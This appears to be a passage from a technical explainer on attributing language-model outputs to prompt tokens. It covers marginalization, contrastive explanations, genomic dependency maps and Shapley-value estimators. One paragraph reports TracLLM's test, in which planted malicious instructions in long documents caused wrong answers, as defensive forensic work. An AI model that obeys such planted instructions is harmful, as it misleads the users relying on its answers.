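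In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) applied the method to text classifiers, weighting each replacement by the probability given to it by BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words. In one example, a classifier gave the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with "not" lowered this to 0.457, so a comparison with that one alternative would make the comma look crucial. But BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it hardly affected the average. Across 500 explanations, words that human annotators had labelled neutral received an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced each word. The lower score fits what people expect of neutral words, though a classifier could have relied on some of them.

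The comma should not get a high score just because one unlikely substitute reverses the meaning. But the answer "Washington" depends on the name in the prompt, and the low score does not reflect this. The averaged contrast measures how much the token helps predict the response for someone who already knows the rest of the prompt, so it is better suited to finding words that carry information the rest of the prompt lacks. The contrast with "Bush" measures how the response would change if someone edited the name, so it is the one to use when checking whether the model used the name or whether a changed name could lead it to a wrong answer.

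### Seven prompts and eight small models

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* applies the score to eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. The seven prompts, adapted from public benchmarks, include unfinished stories, a question about a passage on Cassini, and a misleading question about the year Albert Einstein visited Mars. Each model's response to each prompt came either from always choosing the most likely token or from sampling 500 responses and keeping the most frequent one.

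The paper pairs each score with an entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the token in that position. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The paper computes it first from the rest of the prompt alone and then with the response added. Adding the response nearly always lowered the entropy, and lowered it more for tokens with high scores. Tokens with scores near zero mostly had low entropy too, except in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the two oldest models.

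The paper interprets the exceptions as "noise tokens", which the context does not determine and which do not affect the response, and treats large numbers of them as a sign of incomplete training. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Part of the pattern follows from how the score is defined, since a model that is nearly certain of the actual token cannot give it a score much above zero. A well-trained model should also be uncertain about some irrelevant words, such as the first name of a character who appears once. GPT-2 is both the smallest model in the test and one of the oldest, so its size could explain its uncertainty just as well as its training does.

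A score near zero can reveal little about a token's position. For the question "When was the Cassini launched?", Llama's response began with "1997?", as if it were finishing the question. The question mark in the prompt scored close to zero. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, was 12.15 between the model's predictions for that position without and with the response. This divergence equals minus the average score of tokens drawn from B. So a typical substitute would have made the response far less likely, even though the response was about as likely with the actual token as it was on average over all substitutes. Given the response, the most likely token for that position was "in", which gives "When was the Cassini launched in 1997?"

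Negative scores also helped improve the same prompt. The prompt labelled its text "Passage:". Llama's tokenizer splits that word into two tokens, and the second, "age", had a negative score. The most probable substitute was "entence". Changing the label to "Sentence:" turned a confused response into a coherent one that began "The answer is 1997." Even the nonsense label "Passentence:" had this effect. The paper concludes that the passage-and-question format was probably rare in Llama's training data.

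The negative score has a simpler explanation. The original response went on to discuss "a simple declarative sentence", and a response about a sentence fits a prompt labelled "Sentence". The score measured this fit with the old response, so it could not predict that a new response would be better. The case shows that negative scores can suggest edits worth trying, but someone still has to run the model again and read the result.

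In a broader check, the paper ran the models again. For each prompt token, it took the most likely substitutes, up to a total probability of 90%, and generated a new response with each one. Tokens with scores far from zero, in either direction, produced more varied responses and fewer exact copies of the original. The score is therefore related to what the models write, not only to the probability of a fixed response. However, tokens with scores near zero also had fewer substitutes, which may partly explain why their responses varied less.

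The paper also compares its score with five other attribution methods on six of the models and reports that it was usually better or close behind. Seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking, and the experiment doesn't test long documents or models of the size that most people use. The paper calls the method free of parameters, which is true in that the user has no settings to adjust, but weighting substitutes by B is still a choice, and the "Washington" example shows how much that choice can affect the results. The full sum also takes a lot of computation, so the paper suggests restricting it to the most likely tokens.

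### Sampling replacements with ReAGent

A cheaper approach is to replace many tokens at once, at random, and see which ones tend to be missing when the response becomes unlikely. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, do this for one generated token at a time. Their method needs only the model's output probabilities, and works as follows:

1. Give every token in the context a random starting score.
2. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with predictions from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.
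3. Measure the fall in the probability of the generated token.
4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others by the same amount. If the probability rose instead, do the reverse.
5. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. Stop if the generated token is still among the model's top three predictions, and otherwise return to step 2.

If the probability falls by 0.4, for example, each replaced token gains log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and every other token loses 0.85. An irrelevant token replaced along with an important one gets the same credit in that round, and only further rounds can separate their totals. After the last round, a softmax turns the totals into positive scores that add up to 1. Zhao and Shan average the results of three runs to reduce the effect of chance.

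These scores are not in nats and cannot show that a token made the output less likely. Because each round adds to the totals, a longer run also tends to concentrate the final scores on fewer tokens. The scores are therefore best read as a ranking. Predictable words may be a problem here too, since RoBERTa can put the original word back.

Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. One task used prompts such as a story about arriving in Tennessee and staying in "my favorite city", which GPT-2 completed with "Nashville" whether or not an irrelevant sentence came in between. ReAGent gave most weight to "Tennessee" and "city", while Integrated Gradients also gave weight to the irrelevant sentence. The other tasks were answering why-questions about short stories and continuing biographies. Averaged over models or over tasks, ReAGent had the best result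 in 17 of 18 comparisons with seven other methods. It led less consistently in individual cases. For instance, LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of random changes, did much better on one of the two measures for biographies with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

Zhao and Shan also tried replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary and with random ones of the same part of speech. Surprisingly, random tokens did better than RoBERTa's predictions on all six models when measured by whether removing high-scoring tokens changes the output, and on four of six when measured by whether keeping those tokens preserves it. But they needed 3,000 to 5,000 rounds on average, compared with 100 to 400 for RoBERTa's predictions. The main reason to use natural replacements in ReAGent is therefore speed. The advantage of random tokens is also hard to interpret, because both measures use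 the scores as probabilities of keeping or removing tokens, and the longer runs may have helped by concentrating the scores.

### Why this token and not that one?

All of these methods compare different inputs. An analyst can also compare different outputs to help explain why the model wrote one word and not another. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) call the word the model wrote the "target" and the rejected alternative the "foil". Their simplest version measures how much erasing an input token lowers the target's score, and subtracts how much it lowers the foil's.

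"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 completes with "barking". An ordinary explanation gives most of the credit to "from", the word just before the gap. This is reasonable because "from" calls for a word ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit. "Dog" becomes important when the explanation compares "barking" with "crying", and "stop" becomes important when it compares "barking" with "walking", since people more often want to stop something unpleasant.

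Subtracting the foil's score from the target's also gives the same result whether the scores are logits or log-probabilities, because the softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same sum. Nguyen found that logits and log-probabilities rank prompt tokens differently when the target is scored alone, so the subtraction removes one source of disagreement between attributions. Plain probabilities can still give a different result.

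Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. After "Katherine can't help", for example, "herself" is right and "himself" is wrong, and the deciding word is "Katherine". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary scores did, and the improvement was usually larger when that word was further away. Ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random numbers. These results show agreement with grammar, but they don't establish what the models used. A model could predict "herself" for some other reason, and a faithful explanation would then differ from the grammatical one.

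Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 considered likelier, and collected 4,000 answers.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanation rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
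| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrastive explanations improved the students' accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points over the ordinary ones. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students did little better than chance with any explanation. Contrast made erasure seem much more useful, and this change was far larger than the change in accuracy.

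The choice of foil matters as much as the choice of baseline, so an analyst needs a rule for it. For failures on realistic benchmarks, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses the highest-ranked token among the model's top ten predictions that would have led to a more correct continuation. If there is none, it searches the top ten predictions of a stronger model from the same family, and if that also fails, a person chooses the foil. The model might well have generated a foil found in the first step, but it may have assigned almost no probability to one chosen by a person, so explanations based on these two kinds of foil need separate labels.

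Sarti and colleagues used contrasts to study gender bias in translation. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it". They put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir ...", meaning "He/She is a ...", and had a model translate each one into English. It chose "she" for only five. The difference between the model's probabilities for "He" and "She" correlated with the share of women in each occupation, taken from US labour statistics. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.44 and was statistically significant. The probability of the chosen pronoun alone had a correlation of only 0.01 with how far each occupation was from an even gender split.

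The contrast worked less well for the attributions. Differences in the credit given to the occupation word did not correlate significantly with the share of women for any of three gradient methods. One reason may be that Sarti and colleagues reduced each attribution to its size before subtracting, whereas Yin and Neubig subtract the scores of the two words first and then compute the attribution. If an occupation pushed "He" up and "She" down by the same amount, the two sizes would be equal and their difference would be zero. The experiment provides good evidence that the model associates occupations with gender, but little support for this way of attributing the bias to a word.

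### Trying every substitution in DNA and proteins

A text model may have more than 100,000 possible substitutes for each token, but DNA has only three alternatives for each letter, or base. Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, therefore tried every one. Most of their analyses used models that predict each base from the sequence on both sides. They changed the base at position i, ran the model again, and recorded how the predictions changed at every other position j. The dependency of j on i is

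e(i, j) = max | log₂ [odds(base k at j | i changed) / odds(base k at j | original)] |

The odds are p/(1 − p), and the maximum covers the three substitutes at i and the four possible bases k at j. If a change at i raised the probability of a base at j from 0.1 to 0.9, the odds would rise from 1/9 to 9, and the dependency would be log₂ 81, or about 6.3. The result is a map of every position against every other, because there is no single response to explain.

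Such a map can reveal which bases pair in transfer RNA, a small molecule whose folded shape is held together by pairs of matching bases. In one yeast transfer RNA, the T at position 1 pairs with the A at position 72. When Tomaz da Silva and colleagues changed the T to an A, the largest effect at position 72 was on the odds of a T, the base that would restore the pair. Across 172 yeast transfer RNAs, the dependencies identified the paired bases almost perfectly. Substituting the base gave better results than masking it or using gradients.

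The formula takes the largest effect and does not weight substitutions by how likely they are, so predictable bases can score high. This matters in biology, where evolution has often preserved the most important bases and so made them easy to predict. A marginalised contrast would reach its ceiling at these positions. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues also compared influence with predictability directly, by averaging each substitution's effects over all other positions and comparing the result with an older score based only on how unlikely the new base was. For 8,635 mutations in nine human promoters, the DNA regions where gene activity starts, the average effect tracked measured changes in activity better than the older score did. It also did better than scores based on comparing species, and about as well as Borzoi, a model trained specifically to predict gene activity. In ClinVar, a database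 of medically relevant mutations, it again did better than the older score but did not outperform the comparisons between species.

Changing one base at a time still misses redundancy. Long runs of A or T are easy to predict, but altering one letter hardly affects the predictions for the rest, because the run is still recognizable from the other letters. In the short stretches where proteins bind to DNA, changing any base can disrupt the whole site, so these stretches appear on the map as dense blocks. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues used the blocks to find binding sites in yeast about as well as a method built from experimental binding data. In the bacterium *E. coli*, their maps led them to four previously unreported RNA structures, which chemical experiments in living cells then supported. Few attributions for text have had a comparable check against measurements made outside the model.

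Some patterns on the maps come from the model's design. The Nucleotide Transformer models predict six bases at a time, which produces artificial six-by-six blocks. Evo reads DNA in one direction, so it cannot show how a base affects the ones before it. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues ran it on both strands of the DNA to fill in the map, but it still produced errors at the start of a transfer RNA, probably because the model had too little preceding sequence to recognise it. The Bayes' rule calculation for prompt tokens might help, since it would let Evo predict each base from the sequence on both sides, using four runs per position.

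Training data made a larger difference. Models trained only on human DNA failed to learn the structure of human transfer RNA, while models trained on many species learned at least part of it, even when none of those species was human. A blank area on a map may therefore mean that the model never learned a real relationship. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* applies the same analysis to a newer model and finds dependencies among binding sites, coding regions and the boundaries where cells cut and join RNA.

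Proteins are built from 20 amino acids, which is still few enough to test every substitution at every position. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) set each position to each of the 20 amino acids in turn and record the change in every logit at every position. They call their version the categorical Jacobian. A protein of 100 amino acids needs 2,000 altered sequences and yields four million numbers, which they reduce to one value for each pair of positions. High values should mark pairs that touch when the protein folds.

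They tested this on 1,431 proteins with a 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. For each protein of length L, they took the L/2 highest-scoring pairs that were far apart in the sequence. On average, 80% of these pairs were in contact, compared with 67% for a standard statistical method that compares related proteins and 87% for a predictor trained on known structures. ESM-2 was never trained on structures, so it must have learned these relationships from sequences alone.

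Zhang and colleagues also varied how much they changed the input. Moving it slightly towards another amino acid barely affected ESM-2's output. Larger steps identified contacts more accurately, and a complete substitution worked best. This is a reason for caution about gradient methods, which measure the effect of very small changes, although the evidence comes from one protein model.

The approach may not carry over easily to RNA. Teng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL*, report that the categorical Jacobian is noisy there because each position has only four logits to compare. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues did find paired bases in most RNA families with high accuracy, but they used a different formula and measured accuracy as the chance that a true pair scores higher than a false one. That chance can be high even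 when many false pairs score well, because false pairs are so much more numerous. Teng and colleagues keep the substitutions but record changes in the model's internal vectors, which have hundreds of numbers per position. On a short RNA hairpin, they detected a pair that two bulges had shifted out of line. These changes are less directly linked to the output, since an internal vector can change without affecting what the model predicts.

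## How do Shapley values divide credit among parts of a prompt?

Changing one position at a time underrates any evidence that appears more than once in the input. Shapley values avoid this by also measuring what a source adds when other sources are missing. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among players who cooperate in a game. In attribution, the players are the sources in the prompt, and the value function v(S) gives the winnings of each set of sources S.

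For n sources, the Shapley value of source i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the change in score from adding i to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings of the sources in which exactly those in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution of i over all orderings.

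There are six orders for the three Cassini sentences. The table gives the number of nats that each sentence adds.

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.517 | 2.067 | 0.217 |

In the first row, A raises the score from −5.0 to −0.5, B then raises it to −0.3, and C to −0.2. Whatever order a row uses, the sentences keep their usual places in the prompt. Every row adds up to 4.8 nats, so the averages do too, apart from rounding.

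Whichever of A and B comes first adds about 4 nats, and the other then adds less than 1. Each comes first in half the orders, so both get a large share. Leave-one-out measures only what a sentence adds when it comes last, so it gave A 0.6 and B 0.2.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on 300 long documents, each with five copies of a malicious instruction planted at random places. Each method picked the 100-word passages most responsible for the model's wrong answer. With leave-one-out, only 17% to 21% of the chosen passages contained the instruction, because the remaining copies could still produce the wrong answer when one was removed. With Shapley values estimated from five orderings of the passages, the share was 68% to 79%. Scoring each passage alone in the prompt did better still, at 94% to 98%, and ran more than 100 times faster. A single copy was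 enough to produce the wrong answer, so averaging over combinations had little benefit.

### The four axioms

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing v that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: this is another name for completeness. The Cassini values add up to the full 4.8 nats.
- Symmetry: two sources get equal values if adding either one to any set of the others has the same effect. Two copies of a sentence would get equal values unless their positions in the prompt affect the model differently.
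- Null player: a source gets zero if adding it never changes the score.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. The log-likelihood score is a sum over response tokens, so an analyst can compute values for each token and add them up. This would not work for the plain probability of the response, which is a product.

Without additivity, other divisions are possible. For example, giving A, B and C 1.6 nats each would satisfy the other three axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues that adding two games together usually means nothing, so the axiom is mainly a mathematical convenience. This objection is weaker for language models, because the sum of the token scores is what the analyst wants to explain.

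The four axioms do not help to choose the value function v. Intervening and conditioning lead to different value functions, and the Shapley values of both satisfy all four axioms.

### Estimating the values with fewer runs

Computing exact Shapley values takes one model run for every subset of the sources, or 2ⁿ runs for n sources. The three Cassini sentences need eight runs, ten sources need 1,024, and twenty need over a million. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which defends Shapley values as explanations of how language models process financial text, lists this amount of computation as a notable limitation.

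The simplest estimate averages each source's gain over randomly chosen orders. With n sources, each order needs n − 1 new runs, and all orders share the runs with no sources and with every source. For twenty sources and 100 orders, this takes 1,902 runs. The estimates add up to the right total because the gains in each order add up to that total.

The individual values are less certain. Their standard error is the standard deviation of a source's gains across orders, divided by the square root of the number of orders. Sentence A adds either more than 4 nats or less than 1, depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 1.89. Its standard error is therefore 0.60 after ten random orders and 0.19 after 100. For C, the standard error is only 0.04 after ten orders. Shapley values are thus hardest to estimate for redundant sources, where they are most useful.

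Kernel SHAP, the best-known alternative, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for one score per source such that v(S) is as close as possible to v(none) plus the scores of the sources in S. The scores must add up to the correct total, and the squared error for each set has the weight

(n − 1) / [m × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where m is the number of sets of that size. With ten sources, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has a weight of 0.0014. As Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explain, a regression on every set gives exactly the Shapley values. For the Cassini sentences, all six sets between none and all have the same weight, and the regression returns 2.517, 2.067 and 0.217.

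In practice, Kernel SHAP samples sets according to these weights. Each sampled set takes only one run and helps to estimate every source's score. Covert and Lee found that the variance of the estimates was inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. They also suggest pairing each sampled set with its complement, the set of all the other sources. On four tabular datasets, pairing reached the same accuracy about nine times as fast on average. An analyst can stop sampling when the largest standard error falls to, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

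Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changed the sampling rule to choose a set size at random, with every size equally likely, and then draw a random set of that size. Their estimates had about half the error of those from the standard SHAP software. Musco and Witter also proved an accuracy guarantee for a number of runs roughly proportional to n log n. Later work proved guarantees for Kernel SHAP as well.

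Musco and Witter's guarantee is relative to how well the exact Shapley values fit v. This fit can be poor, so even exact Shapley values can be bad predictors of a particular ablation's effect. For sentence A alone, the Cassini values predict a score of −5.0 + 2.517 = −2.48 nats, but the true score is −0.5. When only A is removed, they predict a fall of 2.5 nats, but the true fall is 0.6.

### Scoring new answers with TokenSHAP and llmSHAP

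*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) has the model generate a new answer to each shortened prompt instead of rescoring a fixed response. It compares the new answer with the original using TF-IDF, which counts the words in each text and gives less weight to common ones. The value v(S) is 1 if the answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. This works with commercial models that return only text, but it measures wording rather than meaning. "It is safe to drive" and "It is not safe to drive" share most of their words, so a token that reversed the answer might get little credit.

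TokenSHAP's formula also differs from the Shapley value. For each token, it takes the average similarity over the tested prompts that include the token and subtracts the average over those that lack it. This gives all sets equal weight, whatever their size, which leads to the Banzhaf value. If every set were tested, the formula would give 2.50, 2.05 and 0.20 for the Cassini scores, a total of 4.75. These results are close to the Shapley values.

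Small samples cause a bigger problem. For a prompt of n tokens, TokenSHAP always tests the n versions that each omit one token, and adds a random sample of other versions. With only those n versions, the Cassini sentences would score 0.45, −0.15 and −0.30, although each makes the answer more likely. Using only those versions always gives the same ranking as leave-one-out, so redundant tokens rank low again. In Horovicz and Goldshmidt's test, adding random versions improved on this minimum only when they sampled at least 40% of all token sets. For a 20-token prompt, that would mean generating about 420,000 answers.

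The main TokenSHAP experiment inserted random words into prompts from the Alpaca dataset. TokenSHAP scored the real words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. The difference was 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words directly and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should show no difference on average, so chance or the set-up may account for about half of TokenSHAP's result.

Generating new answers also introduces randomness if the model samples its words. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examined which axioms still hold under this randomness. They did not examine additivity because they never combined two games. The table shows their results for four implementations and the number of answers each needs for ten sources.

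| Implementation | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer each time a set comes up | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| One stored answer per set | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three sources | no | no | yes | 64 |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes | 11 |

Efficiency requires the intermediate scores to cancel. The calculation adds the score for A alone when A joins an empty prompt, then subtracts it when B joins A. If the model answers the prompt containing only A twice and the answers score 0.9 and 0.7, a difference of 0.2 remains. Reusing the first answer removes this difference.

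The sliding window computes Shapley values within a few neighbouring sources while keeping all the others in the prompt. Each source's score is its average over the windows that contain it. With a window of two, Cassini sentences A, B and C would get 2.4, 1.1 and 0.1 nats, a total of 3.6. B loses about half its credit because A always stays in the prompt when the window covers B and C. If C stood between A and B, no window would contain both A and B, and their scores would drop to 0.65 and 0.2, assuming the move left v unchanged. The shortcut therefore works poorly when redundant passages are far apart.

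The axioms guarantee less here because each stored answer is a random sample. A source that makes no difference to the model can get a nonzero score if the answers with and without it happen to differ, and the null-player axiom applies only if their recorded scores match. A better target is the Shapley values computed from the average score of each set of sources. Covert and Lee show that these equal the average of the Shapley values from many random games, so averaging over repeated answers should approach them, although efficiency will not hold exactly in any one run. Rescoring a fixed response avoids the problem because the response's probability does not depend on which words the model samples.

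Naudot and colleagues also tested the methods on a task in which gpt-4.1-mini had to name a likely disease from a list of symptoms. They treated each symptom as a source and compared answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which captures meaning better than TF-IDF does. They measured each method's speed and its agreement with the full calculation that generates new answers every time. The full calculation with stored answers agreed most consistently, leave-one-out's agreement varied considerably with the number of symptoms, and a window of three was in between. Between four and ten symptoms, running time grew exponentially for both full calculations and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and the window of three.

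A window can save much of the time with a moderate loss of agreement, at least on short lists. But the reference values were random, so some of the disagreement is noise that no method could avoid. The timings also come from only two runs for each number of symptoms.

### TokenShapley and the nearest-neighbour vote

Despite its similar name, *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes v(S) differently, without running the language model on an ablated prompt. It stores every token of the context with a hidden state, a vector that represents the words before it. For a token in the response, it computes the same kind of vector from the question and the response so far, and finds the stored vectors closest to it. The closest tokens in S then vote, and v(S) is 1 if the vote produces the response token and 0 otherwise.

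In all the experiments, only the single nearest neighbour votes. Suppose the response token is "1997" and the three nearest context tokens are, in order, "1997" from sentence A, "2004" from sentence C and "1997" from sentence B. The vote succeeds whenever A's token is present, and also when B's is the only one present. Averaging each token's effect over the six orders in which the tokens can be added gives 5/6 to A's token, 1/3 to B's and −1/6 to "2004", which sometimes blocks the right answer. These add up to 1, the value of a successful vote. The rule is simple enough to compute exact values without trying every set of tokens. The time needed is proportional to the number of context tokens, or to its square if several neighbours vote.

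The drawback is a narrow definition of contribution, in which a context token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the response token. In the French translation of "The dog is black", no English word could get positive credit for "noir".

TokenShapley suits tasks where the answer copies words from a passage. On QuoteSum, where people have marked the passage that supports each short answer, it found the right passage 92.5% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares hidden states directly. These labels test corroborative attribution, not contributive attribution. Xiao and colleagues also measured how far the log-probability of news summaries fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences. It fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and 1.38 for ContextCite, which fits a simple model to the results of 64 ablations. With only eight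 ablations, the fall for ContextCite was 0.88. ContextCite has an advantage in this test because it models the same log-probability, but that log-probability also shows whether the language model depends on a source.

The sizes of the scores from these methods are not comparable, because each method divides up a different quantity.

| Method | What v(S) measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for a fixed response | log-probability of the original response | nats |
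| TokenSHAP | shared wording between a new answer and the original | similarity, then normalised |
| llmSHAP | shared meaning between a new answer and the original | similarity |
| TokenShapley | success of a nearest-neighbour vote for one response token | 0 or 1 |

An analyst can still compare rankings if the methods use the same sources, but the rankings may differ because the methods define different games, as well as because of estimation error. Later adaptations can add to the differences. For example, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets TokenShapley's negative values to zero before summing them over a passage, so the totals no longer satisfy efficiency.

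### Should fragments of a prompt count?

Most of the sets in a Shapley calculation are unlike anything a person would write. The formula gives the same total weight to every size of S, from empty to all the other words. For a word in a 20-word question, half the weight therefore falls on cases where it is added to at most nine of the other words. Leave-one-out removes only one word at a time, so Shapley values depend much more than leave-one-out scores on how the model handles out-of-distribution inputs.

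Using larger sources, such as whole sentences or documents, reduces the problem, as it does for deletion. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) describes SyntaxSHAP, a method that works with grammatical units larger than a token. But even grammatical phrases can make an odd prompt when most of the sentence is missing.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) objects more generally that game theory lets any group of players cooperate, whereas an explanation should perhaps ignore some sets of features. On this view, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that relevant features can get a Shapley value of zero while irrelevant ones get a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that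 irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

Suppose a filter passes a message if it has a signature or has no link, and one message has both a signature and a link. The signature guarantees that the message passes, and the link is irrelevant by this definition. But if all four combinations of signature and link are equally likely, the Shapley values are 3/8 for the signature and −1/8 for the link.

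The negative value makes sense as a description of the filter, because links make messages less likely to pass. But it would mislead someone who wants to know what was enough to get this particular message through. The proofs show that Shapley values are not a reliable way to answer that question, but they do not show that the values are wrong about average effects.

### The order of text and of causes

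Shapley values give equal weight to every order in which the parts of a prompt can be added, although the prompt has its own order and the things it describes may cause one another. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the symmetry axiom and keeps the other three. The analyst chooses a weight for each order and can assign zero to orders that put an effect before its cause or a later event before an earlier one.

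If parts are added only in the order they appear in the text, the first row of the Cassini table gives the scores: 4.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C. This order also gives the first speaker more credit than the second in the café example of Sengupta and colleagues. The calculation needs only n + 1 runs, and every set is the beginning of a real prompt, so most of the strange fragments disappear. But moving B to the front would give it 4.0 nats and leave A with 0.7, even if the model still used both sentences in the same way.

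Frye and colleagues tested asymmetric Shapley values, taking steps in time order, on one-second brain recordings with 178 time steps, which a network classified by whether a seizure was under way. The asymmetric scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values were spread over the whole recording. They also trained separate networks on the first part of each recording, and the accuracy of these networks closely followed the running total of the asymmetric scores. A low score for a late step therefore means that the step adds little to the earlier ones, though the original network may still have used it.

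*Causal Shapley Values* criticises asymmetric Shapley values for being sensitive to causal links that have no effect. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is "yes", each input has a Shapley value of 1/4 for an output of 1. If the analyst declares that the first input precedes the second, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2 respectively, even though the data and model are unchanged.

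The paper's alternative can keep all orders and account for causal relationships in v instead. In its example, the season affects the temperature but not the reverse, and a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Setting the season changes the expected temperature and therefore the expected prediction, so the season gets credit for its indirect effect.

Both approaches need information that a prompt rarely provides. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python that includes both, requires the user to supply at least a partial causal order. This is reasonable for age and education in census records, but two sentences in a retrieved document may have no such order. The order of the text is a poor substitute when a search engine decided which passage came first.

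### When the effect is joint

Efficiency requires the method to divide the whole effect among the inputs, even when no input produces any part of it alone. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. The product has an expected value of zero unless every input is known, so all inputs get equal credit, even if one is far larger than the rest.

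Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in text. A model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie from two passages, one saying that Alice is taller than Bob and the other that Bob is taller than Charlie. If the two passages together raise the score by 4 nats and either one alone does nothing, each has a Shapley value of 2. But two redundant passages, either of which would raise the score by the full 4 nats, also get 2 each. Leave-one-out distinguishes the cases, because removing either passage lowers the score by 4 nats when both are necessary and by 0 when they are redundant. It needs only n + 1 runs, so there is a good case for reporting leave-one-out scores alongside Shapley values. A model with explicit interaction terms could also distinguish the cases.

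Wang and colleagues consider the halving a form of dilution. They average only the largest marginal contributions, for example the top 20%, which would bring each passage close to 4 nats in both cases. This gives up efficiency, so the scores no longer measure how much of the effect each passage accounts for, and it still does not distinguish necessary passages from redundant ones. It is useful for tracing an attack, where the aim is to find every passage involved.

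Because the total is fixed, repeating a source can also take credit away from others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* derives this for perfectly correlated features, and the same arithmetic applies to a copied sentence. With only A and B in the Cassini prompt, their Shapley values are 2.6 and 2.1. Suppose someone pastes in B a second time, and the copy adds nothing to the score when B is already there. Each copy of B then gets 1.37, for a combined 2.73, and A falls to 1.97. B now gets more credit than A only because it was repeated, the kind of inflation that Sengupta and colleagues warn about. Treating all copies as one source prevents this, but the analyst first has to decide whether a paraphrase counts as a copy.

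## How does a simple local model explain a large one?

An analyst can run a model on many versions of a prompt with different sources missing, and then fit a simple formula that predicts the score from which sources were present. The formula's coefficients serve as attributions. Researchers call such a formula a surrogate model because it stands in for the large one. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced for classifiers in 2016. For a fixed response, it works as follows:

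1. Draw random ablations of the prompt. Write each one as a list z, with a 1 for every source that stays and a 0 for every source that goes.
2. Run the model on each ablation and record the score v(z) of the response.
3. Give each ablation a weight π(z). LIME gives more weight to ablations that leave most of the prompt intact.
4. Find the intercept b and coefficients w that minimise Σ π(z) [b + w·z − v(z)]², usually with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small or sets many of them to zero.
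5. Report each source's coefficient as its attribution.

Kernel SHAP uses the same procedure, with weights chosen to produce Shapley values. The surrogate is "local" because it only has to work for variations of one prompt, so each new prompt requires new ablations and a new fit.

### Fitting the Cassini scores

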